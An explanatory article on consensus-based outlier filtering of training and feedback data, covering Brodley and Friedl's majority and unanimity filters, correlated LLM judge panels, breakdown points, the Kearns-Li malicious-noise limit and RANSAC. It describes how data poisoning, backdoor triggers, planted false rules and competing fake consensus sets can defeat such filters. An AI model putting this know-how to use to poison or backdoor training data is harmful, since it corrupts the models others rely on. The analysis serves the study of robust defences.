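# Robustness of consensus-based outlier filtering to deliberately corrupted training and feedback data

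## What is consensus filtering, and when does it work?

Consensus filtering cleans a dataset by keeping the items that agree with the rest, or with models fitted to the rest, and discarding those that disagree. Engineers apply it to training data, the examples a machine-learning model learns from (such as labelled photographs or e-mails marked as spam), and to feedback data, the ratings and comparisons that people or other models give to a system's output. Much feedback comes as preference pairs, each made up of two model responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a common practice in which several language models judge each pair and developers keep only the pairs on which enough judges agree.

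An inlier is a data point from the source one wants to learn about, and an outlier is any other point. Consensus filtering can use only the agreement among points to tell them apart, so it assumes that inliers resemble one another and outliers don't. This assumption usually holds for honest mistakes, since a clerk who mistypes one label in fifty will scatter the errors. It can fail when someone corrupts the data on purpose, because that person has no reason to scatter the errors.

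Deliberate corruption of this kind is data poisoning: adding or altering training data in order to change what the trained model does. The opportunity is large, because developers collect much of their data from strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish outsiders who put corrupted data on the web and wait for a harvesting program to collect it from those who send it straight to a chatbot or spam filter that learns from its users. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts the attacks by aim:

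- General damage, where the model gets worse at everything. In an early case researchers degraded a spam filter with training messages full of words from ordinary mail, so that it began to block ordinary mail.
- One chosen error, where the model fails on a few inputs that the attacker has picked and works normally otherwise.
- A backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image or elsewhere in it.

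General damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Attacks with the other two aims can leave those figures almost unchanged, which is why defenders rely so heavily on filtering the data beforehand. NIST lists only a handful of real cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day in 2016, a campaign of millions of e-mails targeted Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples led VirusTotal to misclassify a whole family of malware. All three systems kept learning from new submissions after release.

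### From random error to a worst-case adversary

Whether a filter works depends on what one supposes about the corruption, and the usual suppositions form a ladder.

The lowest level is independent random error, where each item has a fixed probability of being wrong, regardless of whether other items are wrong.

Huber's mixture model, from the 1960s, introduces an adversary. Each data point comes from the true distribution *X* with probability 1 − ε and from a noise distribution *N* with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)*X* + ε*N*. The corruption share, ε, is the fraction of the data that the adversary controls. The adversary can choose any *N*, but must choose it without seeing the sample and can only add points. A somewhat harsher version also lets the adversary remove honest points, still without seeing the sample.

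Strong contamination is the most severe of the corruption models considered here. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses it throughout. The adversary inspects the clean sample, removes up to a share ε of it, and replaces the removed examples with anything they like. With 1,000 examples and ε at 5 percent, the adversary can replace the fifty honest examples that would have done most to expose the corruption.

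More data reduces random error, because random errors tend to average out, but even against Huber's adversary it can't remove all the error. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why for the simplest case, estimating the centre of a bell curve. If two bell curves have centres a distance of order ε apart, the adversary can choose a noise distribution for each that makes the two mixtures identical. No amount of data can then tell the two cases apart, so an error of order ε is unavoidable. The next section covers breakdown points, which describe how large ε can grow before an estimate becomes worthless.

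### Finding the bad items, or doing well despite them

People who write about filtering often conflate two goals. One is detection, which means correctly identifying the bad items. The other is a good result, which means an estimate or model close to what clean data would have produced.

A filter can give a good result without detecting the false data. The median of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1,000 is 10, and computing it doesn't require deciding which number is false. A filter can also remove every item that looks bad and still give a poor result. Suppose each data point has 100 coordinates, and the honest values of each coordinate follow a standard bell curve around zero. An honest point then typically lies about 10 units from the centre. If an adversary places a tenth of the data 10 units out, all in the same direction, the average moves by about one unit, yet none of the planted points is unusually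 far from the centre. Diakonikolas and Kane describe this problem when they write that in high dimensions outliers can shift the mean a good deal without being identifiable one by one.

NIST separates sanitization, which removes suspect examples before training, from robust training, which changes the learning procedure so that bad examples do less harm. Consensus filtering is a form of sanitization. It tries to get a good result by detecting bad examples, and it can fail to detect them or detect them and still not get a good result.

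### Brodley and Friedl's filters

The standard form of the method for labelled data comes from Brodley and Friedl's *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They had been making land-cover maps from satellite measurements, and took their labels from three existing maps that agreed on only about 20 percent of the Earth's land surface.

1. Split the training data into parts (they used four).
2. Set one part aside and train several different learning algorithms on the others. Theirs were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known example, and a linear machine, which separates the classes by weighted sums of the features.
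3. Have each trained model predict the class of every example in the part set aside. Where the prediction differs from the label, that model tags the example as mislabelled.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, so that each example carries a verdict from every algorithm.
5. Discard the examples with too many tags, and train the final model on the remainder.

"Too many" can mean two things. A majority filter discards an example when more than half of the models disagree with its label. A unanimity filter discards it only when all of them do. (Brodley and Friedl call this second rule a "consensus filter"; here that term covers the whole family.)

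They tested both rules on five datasets: land cover, credit approval, two sets of outdoor image segments, and bush-fire severity in Australia. They added random errors to the training labels at rates from 0 to 40 percent, but only between classes that experts considered easy to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. The errors therefore had some structure, but each occurred independently of the others, so the experiment tested only the weakest form of corruption considered here.

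On the land-cover data, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 87.3 percent to 76.5 percent at 20 percent noise. A majority filter brought it back to 85.0 percent, and a unanimity filter to 82.8 percent. Filtering kept accuracy near its original level with up to 20 percent noise on all five datasets, and with up to 30 percent on the two image datasets.

Because Brodley and Friedl knew which labels they had corrupted, they could also measure detection. These are their land-cover figures, as shares of the good or the bad examples:

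| Error rate | Majority: good discarded | Majority: bad kept | Unanimity: good discarded | Unanimity: bad kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The unanimity filter rarely discards good data but keeps much of the bad data. The majority filter removes more of both. Brodley and Friedl recommend unanimity when data are scarce and majority when they are plentiful. They found that keeping bad examples generally hurt accuracy more than discarding good ones.

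In the bush-fire data, the average training set held 972 days with a fire, graded by severity, and 2,481 days without. Even with no added errors, the majority filter cut the fire days to about 49. A decision tree trained on the remaining data was 70.6 percent accurate, up from 62.0 percent without filtering, because roughly 70 percent of all days had no fire and the tree had learned to predict no fire nearly every time. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the features couldn't distinguish the grades of fire, or that the grades were too subjective. Either way, the filter removed most of a hard-to-classify minority as noise, and accuracy rose as a result.

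It is also unclear how often filtering is the right tool, even for honest errors. *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks* (Smith and Martinez, 2013) tested nine algorithms on 54 datasets without adding artificial errors. Filtering by several algorithms beat filtering by one. But keeping all the data and letting the algorithms vote on the final answer did significantly better than filtering unless the data were very noisy, and filtering first made the vote worse. This was despite the paper favouring the filter by reporting its results at the best discard threshold for each dataset. Brodley and Friedl, who added artificial noise, had found that combining filtering with voting worked best. These results could both hold if filtering helps mainly when many labels are wrong.

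### Three classifiers, each wrong 20 percent of the time

The trade-off follows from arithmetic. Suppose three classifiers work on a two-class task, each is wrong 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

If an example has the correct label, a classifier that errs will contradict that label. The majority filter discards the example when at least two of the three err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

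The unanimity filter discards it only when all three err, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008.

If the example is mislabeled, a classifier that errs agrees with the wrong label. The majority filter keeps the example when at least two classifiers err, again with probability 0.104. The unanimity filter keeps it when at least one errs, with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

A single classifier would have discarded 20 percent of the good data and kept 20 percent of the bad. A majority vote nearly halves both error rates. Requiring a unanimous vote to discard an example makes the loss of good data very rare but misses almost half of the bad data.

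These results depend on two kinds of independence. The label errors must be independent of the models that look for them, which Brodley and Friedl state as an assumption of their approach. The models also must not tend to err on the same examples. If they always err together, three votes are no better than one, and both filters make each kind of mistake with probability 0.2. Suppose instead that the classifiers share a single outcome half of the time and err independently the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two. The majority filter then makes each kind of mistake with probability 0.152, and the unanimity filter discards good examples with probability 0.104, thirteen times the figure under independence.

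Brodley and Friedl's measurements hint that the classifiers' mistakes overlap. At the 20 percent error rate, their nearest-neighbour classifier alone discarded 24 percent of the good land-cover examples. If three classifiers each discarded good examples at that rate, independently of one another, they would unanimously discard about 1.4 percent, but the consensus filter discarded 7 percent. The comparison is rough because the other two classifiers may have been less accurate and some of the "good" examples were probably mislabelled from the start.

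The evidence is much firmer for language models that judge other models' output. Hossain and colleagues convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The formula measures statistical evidence and doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. Their main panel had ten judges and a ρ of 0.21, which makes it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their ρ was 0.56, so that panel is equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and in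 *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

Picking better judges may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found that correlation rose with accuracy on their main benchmark, though there the leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. All of these results come from panels that were not under attack.

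An adversary can plant a false rule in the training data, for instance by labelling a batch of spam that mentions a certain product as legitimate. If the batch is spread evenly through the training set, cross-validation offers little protection. When the procedure sets one part aside, the other three still contain about three quarters of the planted examples, and all three classifiers learn from them. If the honest data contain too little to contradict the rule, each classifier will pick it up. If each then labels such messages legitimate 90 percent of the time, the last row of the table applies to them. The figures in that row are still calculated as if the classifiers' errors were independent.

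| Errors of the three classifiers | Majority discards a good example | Majority misses a bad one | Unanimity discards a good example | Unanimity misses a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each, independent | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.008 | 0.488 |
| 20% each, half shared | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.344 |
| 20% each, fully shared | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 90% each on the planted rule | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

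When all three classifiers share their errors, as in the second and third rows, the majority filter does no worse than a single classifier. Errors that overlap in pairs can make it do worse: if exactly two of the three err whenever any of them does, the majority is wrong 30 percent of the time. Poisoned data is more damaging because it makes each classifier wrong more often. With independent errors, majority voting improves on its members only while each is wrong less than half the time, a condition that Brodley and Friedl attach to their formulas. Above that rate, adding voters makes the vote less accurate. Here the vote misses 97 percent of the planted examples, while a single classifier would have missed 90 percent. An attacker can achieve this without any technique for evading filters, though later attacks added such techniques.

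The good examples in that last row are spam messages about the same product that someone correctly labelled as spam. The majority filter also discards 97 percent of these, which removes most of the evidence against the planted rule. The classifiers are still wrong only 20 percent of the time on every other message, so the filter still catches ordinary mistakes at its usual rate.

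## How much corrupted data can a majority rule survive?

Statisticians measure how much corruption a rule can take by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968 for samples of unlimited size, and Donoho and Huber published a version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state the finite version as follows. Take a rule *T*, a clean sample *x* of *n* values, and every sample *y* that an adversary can make by altering at most *k* of those values. Then

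breakdown point = (1/*n*) × the smallest *k* for which the distance between *T*(*y*) and *T*(*x*) has no upper limit

This definition assumes strong contamination.

### Nine ratings

Suppose nine people rate an answer on a form that accepts any number. Their honest ratings are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, so the mean and median are both 7. An adversary then replaces some of the ratings with 1,000 each, starting with the lowest. The trimmed mean in this table drops the two lowest and two highest ratings and averages the other five.

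| False ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 118 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 2 | 228 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 338 | 206 | 8 |
| 4 | 449 | 405 | 9 |
| 5 | 559 | 603 | 1,000 |

The adversary can make the mean arbitrarily large by changing one rating. If they replace the 5 with a number *M*, the mean becomes (58 + *M*)/9. The breakdown point of the mean is therefore 1/9.

The trimmed mean is a very simple consensus filter that discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If it drops two of nine ratings from each end, it can remove two false ratings at the top, but a third would leave one in the average, so its breakdown point is 3/9. A rule that drops *m* of *n* values from each end breaks down at (*m* + 1)/*n*.

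The median of nine ratings is the fifth in order. If four ratings are false, five are honest, and the median can't be higher than the highest honest rating or lower than the lowest. With five false ratings, the adversary can put the median anywhere, so the median's breakdown point is 5/9. The median is also a majority rule in the ordinary sense, because if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the median of an odd number of votes is the majority's answer.

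This definition is not useful for most rating forms because their scales are fixed, and nobody can push an average of ratings from 1 to 10 "arbitrarily far". In *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, Maunu and Lerman (2019) face the same difficulty in a geometric problem where the distance between any two answers is limited. They count an estimator as broken once an adversary can prevent it from recovering the exact answer.

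For ratings, robustness can be measured by how far a few raters can move the result. On a scale from 1 to 10, two raters can raise both the mean and the median from 7 to 8 by replacing the two lowest ratings with 10s. If they instead replace the two highest with 1s, the mean falls to 5.3 and the median to 6. The median's advantage here is much smaller than in the table. Five raters can raise the median to 10, but the mean only to 9.1.

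### Why one half is the ceiling

For large samples the median's breakdown point is one half, and under fairly general conditions no rule does better. Davies and Gather illustrate the reason with a sample of six numbers:

1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

Suppose a list contains three small numbers and three large ones. An adversary added one of these groups, and the other is honest. The list is the same whichever group is honest, so a rule that uses only the list gives the same answer in both cases. If the true values in the two cases are λ = 1,000 apart, that answer is wrong by at least 500 in one of them. The adversary can make λ, and therefore this error, as large as they like.

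The same idea gives a short proof for any sample. Suppose a clean sample has an even number of values. Sample A raises the second half of the values by λ, and sample B lowers the first half by λ, so each differs from the clean sample in half its values. A is also B with every value raised by λ. If the rule follows shifts, its estimate for A exceeds its estimate for B by λ, so at least one of the two lies λ/2 or more from the estimate for the clean sample. With an odd number of values n, the adversary needs to corrupt (n + 1)/2 of them, which is a fraction of 5/9 for nine ratings.

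This ceiling applies only to rules that follow shifts, meaning that if every rating rises by 3, so does the estimate. Statisticians call this property translation equivariance. A rule that always returns 7 lacks it and has a breakdown point of 1, because no data can change its estimate. More usefully, Davies and Gather point out that anyone who knows the range in which the true value must lie can use it to get a breakdown point of 1. This works because the range is information from outside the sample. A small set of trusted clean data also provides outside information, and can make learning possible even when most of the data are corrupted, as a later section explains.

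The proof also depends on an adversary who copies the pattern of the honest data exactly. When Davies and Gather change one number in their example from 1.5 + λ to 1.51 + λ, the two groups no longer have the same shape, and a shift-following rule that doesn't break down on this sample is easy to construct, although the median still does. They add that it may be possible to find a very small part of the data that lies close to a straight line even when 99 percent of the data is noise. So one half is the limit against the worst adversary, but particular attacks may well fail even when they corrupt a larger share of the data.

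If five labellers vote that a message is spam and five vote that it is legitimate, a rule that treats the two labels alike has no basis for choosing between them.

A filter usually has to estimate the spread of the honest data as well as their centre, so that it can decide how far away is too far, and the ceiling for estimates of spread can be much lower than one half. If a share Δ of the values are identical, Davies and Gather's bound for these estimates is (1 − Δ)/2. Three of the nine honest ratings are 7s, so Δ is 1/3 and the ceiling is 3/9. The proof again uses a swap, in which the 7s stay where they are and either three of the other ratings are stretched away from 7 or the remaining three are squeezed towards it. The two resulting samples have the same shape at different scales, and a rule whose estimate scales with the data must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

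Common rules fall short of this ceiling. The median absolute deviation, a popular measure of spread, is the median distance of the ratings from their median. If two raters change their ratings to 7, the median doesn't move and no rating is extreme, but five of the nine ratings are now identical, so the measure falls to zero. A filter that discards everything more than three such deviations from the median would then throw out every rating except the 7s.

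### Surviving with the wrong answer

With four false ratings in the table, the median had not broken down, but it had moved from the middle of the honest ratings to the top. The size of this shift in a large sample is easy to calculate.

Suppose the honest data follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A share ε of the sample is false, and the adversary sends all of it off to the far right. The median *m* is the point with half of all the data below it, and only honest data lie below it. If Φ(*m*) is the share of honest data below *m*, then

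(1 − ε) × Φ(*m*) = 0.5, so Φ(*m*) = 0.5/(1 − ε)

When ε is 10 percent, the median is at 0.14, above 55.6 percent of the honest data. When ε is 49 percent, the median still has not broken down, but it is at 2.06, above 98 percent of the honest data.

Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, give formulas for the worst shift that each share of corrupted data can cause in several rules. The table below applies them to the median and to two rules that break down at 25 percent corruption, the trimmed mean and the midrange. The trimmed mean drops a quarter of the data from each end and averages the rest. The midrange is the halfway point between the two values where those quarters end.

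| Corruption share | Median | 25% trimmed mean | 25% midrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 24% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 0.97 | no limit | no limit |
| 49% | 2.06 | no limit | no limit |

The trimmed mean and the midrange have the same breakdown point, yet at 24 percent corruption one can have nearly twice the error of the other. For this reason, Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, consider the whole curve of error against corruption a more accurate description of a rule than its breakdown point. They note that statisticians usually neglect the curve because it is hard to derive.

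No shift-following rule can improve on the worst-case shifts in the median's column. Huber proved this in 1964, according to Martin and Zamar's *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location* (1993). On clean data, however, the median needs about 57 percent more observations than the mean to be equally precise. Croux and Haesbroeck therefore prefer the 25 percent trimmed mean, which wastes less clean data and has a worst-case shift close to the median's at the corruption shares they consider realistic. Their choice seems reasonable if one is confident that the corruption share will stay below a quarter, but an adversary who corrupts more than that can shift the trimmed mean by any amount.

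As corruption approaches one half, the median's shift grows without limit but very slowly, and at 49.9 percent it is still only 2.88. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a general rate for normal data. With *k* corrupted values out of *n*, the error grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of *n*/(*n* − 2*k*). So in practice, the median of bell-shaped data becomes useless well before corruption reaches one half, the point at which the median breaks down.

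The calculation above understates how far an adversary can move the median, because it uses Huber's mixture model. Under strong contamination, the adversary can remove honest points from the left as well as add false ones on the right, which moves the median to the point *m* where Φ(*m*) = 0.5 + ε. At 10 percent corruption, *m* is 0.25, almost double the earlier figure.

The false points don't have to be far away, either. The median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so at 10 percent corruption the adversary gets the same shift of 0.14 by placing the false points at 1, among many honest ones. A filter that removes distant points would not remove them.

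### Why more data doesn't help

A larger sample shrinks only the random part of the error. With 10 percent of the data at the far right, the random error of the median is about 1.4/√*n*. At 100 observations it is 0.14, the same size as the shift caused by the false data. At 10,000 observations the random error falls to 0.014, but the shift is still 0.14 because 10 percent of the added observations are also false. Beyond the first few hundred observations, collecting more data does little to bring the median closer to the true value.

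As the previous section explained, some error of order ε is unavoidable even when the honest data follow a bell curve. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) reports that the unavoidable error rises to order √ε standard deviations when the honest data are known only to have finite variance. If ε is 1 percent, that is about 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

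An example shows where the larger error comes from. Suppose 99 percent of honest values are 0 and 1 percent are 10, so that the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. An adversary who controls 1 percent of the data replaces the 10s with 0s. Nothing in the sample now suggests that the mean is anything but 0. A consensus filter would make the same mistake without any adversary if it discarded the 10s as outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the general problem: two distributions can differ only in their rare extreme values and still have quite different means. (In data with many coordinates the error of many simple rules also grows with the number of coordinates, which a later section takes up.)

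### The limit for learning

A classifier has to get many different inputs right, and this makes the adversary's task easier. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that receives labelled examples one at a time. Each example is honest with probability 1 − β. With probability β an adversary supplies it instead, knowing the true rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li show that a learner can guarantee an error rate below *e* only if

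β < *e*/(1 + *e*)

For an error rate of 10 percent the malicious share must stay below 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1 percent.

The proof uses another swap. Suppose the designers of a spam filter don't know in advance how to treat watch adverts and loan offers. In one world watch adverts are spam and loan offers are legitimate, and in the other it is the reverse. Of the 1,100 training messages labelled as spam, 900 are obviously spam, 100 are watch adverts and 100 are loan offers. The adversary supplied the loan offers in the first world and the watch adverts in the second, so in either world 100 of the 1,100 labels, or 9.1 percent, are false. The 1,100 messages labelled as legitimate also consist of 900 obvious cases and 100 of each disputed kind.

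The training data are therefore identical in the two worlds. However the filter classifies watch adverts and loan offers, it misclassifies a tenth of the real spam or a tenth of the real legitimate mail in at least one world. In general, among messages with a given label, a fraction (1 − β)*e* are honest examples of the disputed kind and a fraction β are false ones. These fractions are equal when β = *e*/(1 + *e*).

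Rearranging the formula shows that a malicious share β of the data can force an error of β/(1 − β). With a fifth of the data corrupted, the learner can't guarantee an error below 25 percent, and with a third it can't guarantee anything better than a coin toss. The median fails only once half the data is corrupted. The classifier's limit is lower because the adversary only has to match the number of honest examples for the disputed kinds of message.

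Several conditions apply:

- The learner has to cope with any mix of examples. If its designers knew that disputed messages made up at most 1 percent of the mail, this particular construction could cost them at most 1 percent.
- The possible rules must include two that disagree in both directions, as the two spam rules do, while agreeing on at least one positive and one negative example. Kearns and Li call this a very weak restriction, and all the families of rules in their paper meet it.
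- The classifier gives each kind of message a fixed answer. One that tossed a coin for every watch advert and loan offer would be wrong about 5 percent of the time on average, so randomness can soften the limit but not remove it.

Random label errors are far less harmful than deliberate corruption. If each label flips independently, many learning algorithms can reach any desired accuracy at any flip rate below one half, given enough data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this with adversarial corruption, where the error rate essentially cannot fall below the share of corrupted data. A filter that worked on 30 percent random noise, as Brodley and Friedl's did on image data, is therefore not guaranteed to work on 10 percent deliberate corruption.

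Adding examples doesn't raise the Kearns and Li limit, and a learner needs many more of them as the malicious share approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the malicious share is a distance Δ below the limit, a learner needs at least on the order of *e*/Δ² examples, plus a term that depends on how rich the family of rules is. For a 10 percent error rate, *e*/Δ² is 1,000 when the gap is one percentage point and 100,000 when it is a tenth of a point, again leaving out constants.

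It is also unclear how much of this range a practical system could use. Kearns and Li show that a rule that comes close to minimising its disagreements with a large enough sample reaches error *e* if the malicious share is below *e*/4, or 2.5 percent in the example. But finding such a rule may require an exhaustive search. The limits are also much tighter for a learner that sees only positive examples. For example, if the rule to be learned requires some subset of 101 yes/no features to hold, the malicious share must stay below 0.1 percent to guarantee an error of at most 10 percent.

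### Chosen targets and fixed budgets

A breakdown point describes a single overall estimate, but an attacker may care about only one input or group of people. In the spam example, the filter makes mistakes only on watch adverts and loan offers.

An adversary needs fewer corrupted examples to gain a majority on a narrow topic than across a whole dataset. Suppose 10,000 honest examples include 100 about a particular product. An adversary who adds 101 contradicting examples has a majority on that product while controlling only 1 percent of the data. Overall accuracy can hardly change, and a median taken over the whole dataset would move by about 0.01 standard deviations. But a majority vote among the examples about that product would always give the adversary's answer. The relevant breakdown point is therefore the one for those 201 examples, and developers rarely know in advance which group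 of examples to check.

A breakdown point is also a share of the data, while an attacker is often limited to a certain number of items. Someone who can place 100 examples controls 1 percent of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.001 percent of a dataset of 10,000,000. If honest examples on the same subject grow along with the dataset, they will outnumber the 100. But if the attacker picks a phrase that never appears in honest data, nothing contradicts the false examples however large the dataset is, so their falling share offers no protection. Experiments on language models, discussed later, test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

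Where accounts are free, an attacker who registers ten of them can outvote nine honest raters. A breakdown point of one half therefore helps only if there is reason to believe that the attacker controls less than half of the ratings. The ratings alone aren't enough to establish this, because an honest majority and a false one can produce the same list. The evidence has to come from something like identity checks or a limit on new accounts.

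## Does repeated random sampling find the honest points?

The median fails once half the data are false, but Davies and Gather's remark about a straight line hidden in 99 percent noise suggests that a filter can do better when the honest points share a pattern. Random sample consensus, or RANSAC, looks for such a pattern. Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published it in 1981 for working out a camera's position from landmarks in its picture, and it is now a standard tool in computer vision. To fit a line, it works as follows:

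1. Draw two points at random, the fewest that determine a line.
2. Fit the line through them.
3. Count the points in the whole dataset that lie within a chosen distance of that line, called the tolerance. These points are the line's consensus set.
4. Repeat with new pairs, and keep the line with the largest consensus set.
5. Optionally, refit the line to all the points in that set.

An ordinary line fit uses every point, so a single distant point can tilt the line badly. RANSAC fits each line to as few points as possible because a small sample has a fair chance of containing no false points.

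How many draws does this take? Let *w* be the share of honest points, *s* the number of points in each sample, and *p* the desired probability of drawing at least one sample with no false points. A sample is entirely honest with probability *w*^*s*, so all of *N* draws fail with probability (1 − *w*^*s*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 1 − *p* gives

*N* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *w*^*s*)

Suppose 40 of 100 points lie on the true line and the other 60 are scattered at random. Then *w* is 0.4, *s* is 2 and *w*^*s* is 0.16. For a 99 percent chance of drawing at least one clean pair, the formula gives log(0.01)/log(0.84) = 26.4, which rounds up to 27 draws. The line through a clean pair will usually have about 40 supporters, while a line through a scattered point will have only a few. RANSAC can therefore find the true line even though most of the data are false. With 99 percent noise, it would need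 about 46,000 draws, which a computer can easily do.

More complicated models need larger samples, and the number of draws then rises steeply. These are the figures for a 99 percent chance of one clean sample:

| Honest share | 2 points per sample | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 12 | 41 |
| 60% | 11 | 57 | 760 |
| 40% | 27 | 448 | about 43,900 |

### When the false points also form a line

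Sampling a pair of honest points only helps if the line through them gets more support than any other line. This is nearly certain when the false points are scattered, but an adversary can place them anywhere, including along a single competing line.

Suppose the adversary places 45 of the 60 false points on a second line. The false line then fits 45 points and the true line fits 40, so RANSAC keeps the false one. A random pair comes from the false line about a fifth of the time, so 27 draws will include such a pair with probability 99.8 percent, and more draws make RANSAC more likely to return the false line.

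The adversary in that example controls 60 percent of the data, which would also be enough to corrupt the median. But RANSAC can also fail when most of the points are honest. For example, 55 honest points might lie on one line and 45 false points on another. If 12 of the honest points are close enough to the crossing to lie within the tolerance of both lines, and the adversary has kept the false points away from it, the false line has 57 points within tolerance and the honest line has 55. RANSAC then chooses the false line, keeping all 45 false points and discarding 43 honest ones.

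The false line contains more points than the true one whenever the false points outnumber the honest points that the false line misses. Here it misses 43, so 44 false points would have been enough. Maunu and Lerman prove a general version for subspaces, which are lines and planes through the origin and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The true subspace is certain to contain the most points if every other subspace of the same dimension misses more honest points than there are false ones.

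One of their examples shows how weak an honest majority can be. Suppose 1,000 honest points lie on a plane through the origin, but 999 of them are at the same spot, so only the last one determines how the plane is tilted. An adversary adds two false points, about 0.2 percent of the data, at a single spot off the plane. Another plane through the origin now contains those two points and the 999, and RANSAC selects it because it contains 1,001 points while the honest plane contains 1,000. RANSAC's breakdown point therefore depends on how the honest points are spread out, and under strong contamination the adversary can also delete the honest points that matter most.

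A smaller tolerance would reduce the overlap where the lines cross, but it would also exclude honest points from their own line, since real measurements are noisy. The adversary also faces a trade-off, because a false line at a narrow angle to the true one picks up more honest points but does less harm if RANSAC chooses it. Reporting the second-best line as well as the best would be sensible. It would show that two lines have strong support, though not which is honest.

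### Finding the largest consensus set is hard

RANSAC's random draws are a shortcut for an exact problem, which is to find the model that the most points agree with. Chin, Cai and Neumann (2018), in *Robust Fitting in Computer Vision*, prove that this problem is hard for models with *d* adjustable numbers. (A line has two, its slope and its height.) Their results rest on the usual assumptions of complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP:

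- The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with *d* and the number of points *N*.
- For a fixed *d*, checking every subset of *d* + 1 points does solve it, in a time that grows roughly as *N* to the power *d* + 2. No algorithm can remove *d* from that exponent altogether.
- No efficient algorithm can guarantee a consensus set arbitrarily close in size to the largest. RANSAC offers no guarantee about how close it comes.

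To fit a line to 100 points, the exact method checks 161,700 triples, which is trivial. To fit a model with six adjustable numbers to 1,000 points, a size that Chin and colleagues consider common in practice, it would have to check about 2 × 10^17 subsets of seven points.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary data may be much easier. The difficulty here is also different from the one in the previous examples, where even an exhaustive search of the 55 honest and 45 false points would return the false line, because that line has the largest consensus set. A guarantee against an adversary therefore requires both that the honest model has the most support and that the algorithm can find it in a reasonable time.

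### Versions with guarantees

Maunu and Lerman prove a guarantee of this kind for a simple form of RANSAC. It draws points until they span a subspace of the required dimension *d*, counts the points within a small angle of that subspace, and stops when it has more than half of the data. The proof assumes that:

- the honest points lie exactly on the true subspace, and every *d* of them span it, which excludes the example with 999 points at one spot;
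- no false point lies on the true subspace, and there are fewer than (*N* − *d* + 1)/2 false points;
- the tolerance is so small that no point outside a candidate subspace counts as lying on it, which excludes the overlap in the 57-to-55 example;
- *d*² is small compared with the number of honest points.

With 500 points and a ten-dimensional subspace, the second condition allows up to 245 false points, or 49 percent. The adversary may put them anywhere off the true subspace, including all on one line through the origin. An earlier, faster variant fails against that arrangement. It draws *d* + 1 points at a time and stops at the first sample that fits in *d* dimensions, on the assumption that only honest points would do so. But any sample with two false points from that line also fits.

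The cost of the guarantee is time. The expected number of draws is about (*N*/*N*_honest)^*d*, where *N*_honest is the number of honest points. If 51 percent of the points are honest, this is about 840 draws for ten dimensions but 500 billion for forty. If there are *d* honest points for every false one, it stays below three draws for any *d*. Maunu and Lerman cite hardness results that put the boundary in about the same place: when the subspace has one dimension fewer than the space around it, recovering it becomes NP-hard once there are fewer than *d* honest points per false one. For ten dimensions this happens at about 9 percent corruption. Between 9 and 49 percent, well-spread honest data still determine the right answer, but a method that always finds it may take impractically long. (Spectral filters, which a later section covers, avoid this search by looking for directions in which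 the data vary suspiciously much.)

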